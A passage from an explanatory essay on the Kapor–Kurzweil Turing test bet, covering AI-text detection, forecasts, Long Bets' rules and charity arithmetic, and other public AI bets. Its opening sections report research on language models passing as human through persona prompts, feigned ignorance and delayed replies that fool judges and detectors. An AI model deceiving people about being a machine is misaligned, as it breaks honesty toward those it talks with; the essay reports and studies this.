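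GPTZero relies on statistical patterns, such as how likely a language model is to choose the same words. People don't notice these patterns, so a model can fool them even when the transcript contains plenty of evidence that it's a machine. Two language models that judged the conversations more as a person would, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were right more than 90 percent of the time when the machine had no persona, but less than 60 percent of the time when it had one.

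The 89 percent figure comes from choosing between two transcripts. On single conversations, which are closer to the separate verdicts in the bet, GPTZero's accuracy was 77 percent. GPTZero was also newer than the models it detected, and its training data may have included their writing. It did poorly at detecting ELIZA, which is not a language model, so a machine built on Kurzweil's original plan might also go undetected. Still, a judge who could paste an interview into such a program would be much harder to fool.

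### How Kurzweil could lose to a capable machine

Kurzweil could lose simply because nobody enters a suitable machine. Companies sell useful AI, and they have little to gain from a system that can answer questions about an invented childhood for two hours. Somebody would have to test the system in long interviews, find where its story stops being believable and fix it.

An ordinary model may need very little work, however. In the Finnish test, the researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own persona prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. The result weakens Benjamin Bergen's suggestion, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that models can seem human but may not be able to work out how. If a prompt is also enough for two hours, Kurzweil could enter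 a model that anyone can use.

Training for honesty could also keep a model from passing. Jones and Bergen point out that a model without instructions would fail by admitting that it is an AI. Subtler habits may remain even when a prompt tells the model to play a persona. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), people and small language models chatted in groups for three minutes, and the people told humans from machines with 72 percent accuracy. The researchers suspect that training for safety and honesty leaves recognizable traces. But the machines' messages were more than three times as long as people's and had half as many spelling mistakes, which may explain the result just as well.

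Honesty training has not stopped larger models from passing. Cameron Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models" and that they seem to be really good at it. Developers could also train a model to play the character instead of relying on a prompt. A judge is probably more likely to talk the machine out of its role, because it has to resist every attempt for two hours, with three judges.

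A machine can also reveal itself by performing too well. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a 2023 review of how artificial networks compare with the brain, noted that ChatGPT might seem inhuman because it replied too quickly and made too few errors. Replies are easy to slow down. Wu and colleagues delayed each message by about 0.3 seconds per character, or about 30 seconds for a 100-character reply.

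Machines have a harder time hiding what they know. Some of the most accurate verdicts in Jones and Bergen's games came from judges who took a player's ignorance as a sign that the player was human. A persona prompt can include an instruction to feign ignorance, but the ignorance has to fit the persona. Someone posing as a nurse can plausibly know nothing about chess openings but should be able to describe a night shift. Models have managed this for 15 minutes, but over two hours a machine must also remember what it has pretended not to know.

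### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have disagreed widely about the bet. Barnett (2020) put the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2025, the forecast from 525 participants was 85 percent. On Manifold, the odds in 2025 were about 52 to 60 percent.

The wording of the two questions does not explain the gap. Metaculus's question is whether an AI will complete the test in the bet. Manifold's is *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, and its page quotes the bet's rules at length. If anything, Manifold's figure should be higher, since Kurzweil would also win if Kapor conceded.

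Forecasters may instead have different tests in mind. Metaculus (2022) also asks when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, and in October 2025 the median answer was 10 May 2029. That implies a somewhat better than even chance of a pass by the end of 2029, much closer to Manifold's odds than to the 85 percent on Metaculus's question about the bet. Some forecasters may expect the committee to appoint ordinary people as judges, while others expect specialists in exposing machines. The gap could also arise partly because Manifold traders who think the odds are wrong may have to tie up their play money for years before they are proved right.

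## How well does the bet work as a way to settle a public disagreement?

Kevin Kelly and Stewart Brand started Long Bets because people who predict the future rarely have to answer for it. In the article that launched the site, Baer and colleagues complained that most predictions carry no risk for the people who make them. The public tends to remember only the few that come true. In *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kelly wrote that he also wanted people to think further ahead and to record the reasoning behind their forecasts.

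Kelly's favorite precedent is a 1980 bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich thought natural resources were running short and bet that the prices of five metals would rise over ten years. They fell by almost half. Kelly says Simon's win nearly ended the argument about scarcity among environmentalists. If so, people read too much into the result, because metal prices over a single decade also depend on recessions, new mines and luck.

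### How the rules serve that purpose

The Long Now Foundation makes bettors use their real names because it wants people to stand behind their opinions. Bettors must also publish arguments for why the subject matters and why they expect to win, so that the public can later compare the arguments with what happened. A bet must last at least two years, with no maximum.

The odds are always even, and nobody can win partially. The foundation says that "odds-making is for gamblers" and that a plain win or loss forces the bettors to write clear terms.

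The stakes are donations because private gambling is illegal in the United States. Both sides give their money to the foundation when they make the bet, and they can immediately deduct it from their taxes. The foundation invests the money and keeps half of the growth to run the site. The winner's charity gets the original stakes and the other half of the growth. The foundation can't legally guarantee that payment because it already owns the money, but publicly breaking its word would ruin the service.

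### What this bet does well and badly

The essays are the most useful part of Kapor and Kurzweil's bet because they show mistakes in both men's reasoning that a record of only their names and a date would not. Kapor underestimated what a machine could learn from text, and Kurzweil wrongly expected the software to come from brain scans.

The two men also agreed on a procedure before either could know which details would help him. If they were negotiating now, Kapor would have good reason to insist that judges be allowed to use detection software, and Kurzweil to refuse. If they fall out or die, the foundation can still name a winner.

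Even odds show only that Kurzweil thought a pass more likely than not and that Kapor thought the opposite. Either man could have been 55 percent sure or 99 percent sure. Kapor's later offer to quadruple the stakes is weak evidence of greater confidence, since someone who is 60 percent sure also expects to gain from a bigger bet at even odds. Even odds also prevent bets between some people who disagree a lot. If one person thinks an event 60 percent likely and another thinks it 95 percent likely, both would want the same side.

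One result is also weak evidence of who forecasts better. If half of all pundits pick the right side 70 percent of the time and the other half do so 50 percent of the time, a pundit who wins one bet has a 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58 percent, chance of belonging to the better half. Five wins in a row would raise that to 84 percent, but five 27-year bets, made one after another, would take 135 years.

Finally, the test may turn out to measure something other than what the bettors cared about. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt describes how this happened with his own bet. In March 2025 he gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that by 2030 no AI would independently write number theory papers as good as those in a top journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*. He conceded in August 2026, before any AI had met the terms, because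 he expected one to do so very soon.

Litt had assumed that a machine able to write one such paper could write any of them. Instead, models did excellent work in a small part of mathematics and made up for missing human skills with superhuman ones. Kapor and Kurzweil both made a similar assumption, that only a machine with human-level abilities could pass their test.

### Is a long bet a good way to give to charity?

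Jeff Kaufman (2019), in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, asked how sure a bettor must be before a long bet is likely to raise more for charity than investing the same money and donating it later. In his example, two people bet $1,000 each for ten years and the investments grow by 7 percent a year. The $2,000 gains about $1,934, half of which goes to the foundation, so the winner's charity gets about $2,967. If one bettor had simply invested $1,000, his charity would have had $1,967. He needs a chance of winning of at least

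1,967 ÷ 2,967 = 0.66,

or about 66 percent, for the bet to do as well.

The confidence a bettor needs to break even rises with the length of the bet, from 75 percent at 16 years to 90 percent at 32. Kaufman is surprised that an organization devoted to long-term thinking would penalize long bets so heavily.

The same arithmetic for Kapor and Kurzweil depends on when the foundation takes its half. Kaufman assumes it does so at the end. The rules say only that it "is drawn off", which could mean every year, and then the money would grow by 3.5 percent a year instead of 7. With $10,000 a side for 27 years, the results are:

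| When the foundation takes half the growth | Winner's charity gets | $10,000 simply invested | Confidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the end | $72,100 | $62,100 | 86% |
| Every year | $50,600 | $62,100 | Even certainty is not enough |

These figures are illustrative, because the real fund may have grown faster or slower than 7 percent. They also rest on the assumption that money given to the opponent's charity is wasted, but a bettor who admires both charities has less to lose.

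Kaufman (2019), in *Long Term Bets*, estimates that with 2 percent inflation and a 4 percent return above inflation, the foundation would end up with 41 percent of the pot from a 30-year bet. In exchange, the bettors get someone to review their terms and settle disputes. Kaufman thinks friends who trust each other can manage with an email, and suggests that those who want a little more security could have a mutual friend hold the money.

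### Gwern's criticism and a reply

In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the essayist Gwern guessed that the foundation's cautious investments would earn at most 3 percent a year, compared with about 7 percent for the stock market. At those rates, even someone certain of winning a bet longer than about 18 years should expect to raise more for charity by investing the stake in stocks.

Gwern also tried the site in 2017, setting aside $1,200 and offering to bet against predictions he thought had almost no chance of coming true, including one that self-replicating manufacturing machines would be commonplace by 2020. Hardly anyone accepted. By his count, expired predictions had turned out false more than three times as often as true, so the people who made them were badly overconfident.

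By February 2017, after 15 years, Long Bets had only 29 registered bets. Apart from one very large wager by Warren Buffett, the open bets were worth $41,800, and Kapor and Kurzweil's accounted for almost half of that. Gwern recommended allowing uneven odds, investing in a stock index fund and removing the silliest predictions. He thought the foundation should close the site if it didn't make these changes.

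The programmer who wrote the original Long Bets software answered this kind of criticism in the discussion of Kaufman's post. He accepted Kaufman's arithmetic but said nobody makes a long bet to raise more money for charity. The purpose is to state a view clearly and be accountable for it, and bettors probably see the foundation's share as a gift to a cause they like. He added that no ordinary charitable fund would decide who had won a bet after both bettors had died.

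This is a good answer about the money, because if Kapor and Kurzweil had simply donated to their charities in 2002, nobody would still be discussing the donations. It does not justify even odds well, because bettors who state how confident they are can be held accountable for more. Gwern replied that the even-odds rule sabotages all of the site's goals. Another participant complained that people can refuse a challenge and leave their prediction on the site with no mention of the refusal, which is hard to reconcile with accountability.

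### How other bettors settled their disagreements

Buffett's bet was much easier to judge than Kapor and Kurzweil's. He bet the asset manager Protégé Partners that an S&P 500 index fund, which holds the shares of large American companies, would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years, after fees. The bet could be judged from returns that the funds would have reported anyway. Protégé's Ted Seides conceded in May 2017, months before the bet ended, and the index fund won easily, according to Fortune (2018).

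Kelly reports that Buffett put his chance of winning at 60 percent and Protégé put its chance at 85 percent. Both accepted even odds, so the terms alone didn't show that Protégé was more confident. Buffett's 60 percent is below the 66 percent in Kaufman's ten-year example.

But Buffett and Protégé didn't use the foundation's fund. As Gwern explains, each side paid $318,250 for government bonds that would be worth $500,000 in ten years. In late 2012, when the bonds were yielding less than 1 percent a year, the two sides agreed to switch to shares in Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. Girls Inc. of Omaha, the charity Buffett chose, received $2,222,279 instead of the planned $1 million, as Buffett says in a letter reprinted by Hedge Fund Alpha. One of his two reasons for betting was to turn the money he put in into a larger gift, so the programmer was wrong to say that nobody bets for that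 reason.

Gary Marcus was less successful in getting Elon Musk to bet. In 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* mentions that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell suggested registering the bet on Long Bets. Marcus set five conditions, and the offer grew to $500,000 as other people joined in (Marcus 2022, in Fortune), but Musk never replied.

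Marcus had to write the conditions himself because there was no accepted test for AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) says people have to reinvent the definition whenever the subject comes up. In 2024 Musk forecast AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered him a $1 million bet. Marcus says in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor raised this to $10 million. Musk ignored the offer. He also ignored another in 2026, which came after he forecast superhuman AI at all digital tasks by the end of 2027. A bet can hold people to their forecasts only if they agree to it, and Musk faced no obvious consequences for refusing.

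Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their terms, published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024, list ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing a Pulitzer-caliber book and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

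At these odds, Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet makes sense on its face only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Marcus needs only a 9 percent chance, so his taking the bet is almost no evidence of how confident he is. The two men added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

Marcus and Brundage also avoid a serious weakness in Kapor and Kurzweil's terms, which could let Kapor win because nobody organized a test. Their judges can count a task as done if AI could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. But the judges must then decide whether an attempt would have succeeded, as well as what "engaging" and "Pulitzer-caliber" mean.

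The bet is still open as of December 2026. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. That estimate is now hard to defend. Aaronson has reported that AI has since proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and that Levent Alpöge has used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The judges could reasonably count results like these toward the task on discoveries, and perhaps toward another on converting published proofs into a form a computer can check. Brundage's target is still difficult, because if AI fails at both prizewinning books and Oscar-caliber screenplays, it must do all eight of the other tasks for him to win.

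In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus's question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. On a related question, they gave a 96 percent chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030, so Musk may have turned down a bet he was likely to win.

### What forecasting platforms add

Forecasting platforms record how likely people think an outcome is, which a bet at even odds does not. On the Metaculus question that Barnett wrote about Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, hundreds of people have given a probability, and they can change it when they learn something new. Readers can therefore see how opinion moved after each new model or experiment, whereas Kapor and Kurzweil's positions on the register have stayed the same since 2002.

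People who make many forecasts also leave a record that others can check. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scores ten of their own predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, such as math and video, they had named an easier task that they gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing and a harder one that they gave about 20 percent. If those percentages were sound, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Ten results are much better evidence than one, though they are still few.

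One weakness of platforms is that someone still has to write the question. Metaculus could borrow a detailed test from Kapor and Kurzweil, yet forecasters still seem to disagree about how hard the committee will make it. A probability also doesn't include an argument. If the Metaculus forecast proves wrong, it will be difficult to tell what 525 people misunderstood, whereas Kapor's and Kurzweil's essays make each man's reasoning easy to examine.

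### How to write a better bet

Bettors should choose evidence that will exist anyway, as Buffett did, or arrange to produce it. Kapor and Kurzweil could have reserved part of the stakes for the final session and named a person responsible for holding that session. They could also have asked for a practice run with an early chatbot. The chatbot would have failed, but someone would probably have noticed that the rules don't say how many trials a machine has to pass.

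Outside critics can find such gaps before they matter. After Litt questioned the mathematics task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, the bettors narrowed it to 20 papers that rely on material already in computer-readable libraries and required success on all 20. Inviting this criticism before signing would be better still.

Both sides should publish their probabilities, even if the bet has to be at even odds. Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) did this in 2025 in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25 percent, and Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4 percent. Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000, so he needed at least a one in six chance, or about 17 percent, to break even. That falls between their two estimates, so each could expect to gain. Readers can also see from the estimates how far apart they were. Yearly updates with reasons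 would show when and why either of them changed his mind.

A bet that lasts decades also needs questions that can be settled sooner. Kapor and Kurzweil could have added a five-minute test for 2010 and a half-hour test for 2020, with each man estimating the chance that a computer would pass. The results would have shown whose expectations were more accurate while both men still had time to revise them.

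The bettors should also write down what they would conclude if they lost. Kapor, for example, could have said in 2002 whether a machine passing the test would convince him that a machine can understand human experience without a body, or only that it can imitate someone who understands it.
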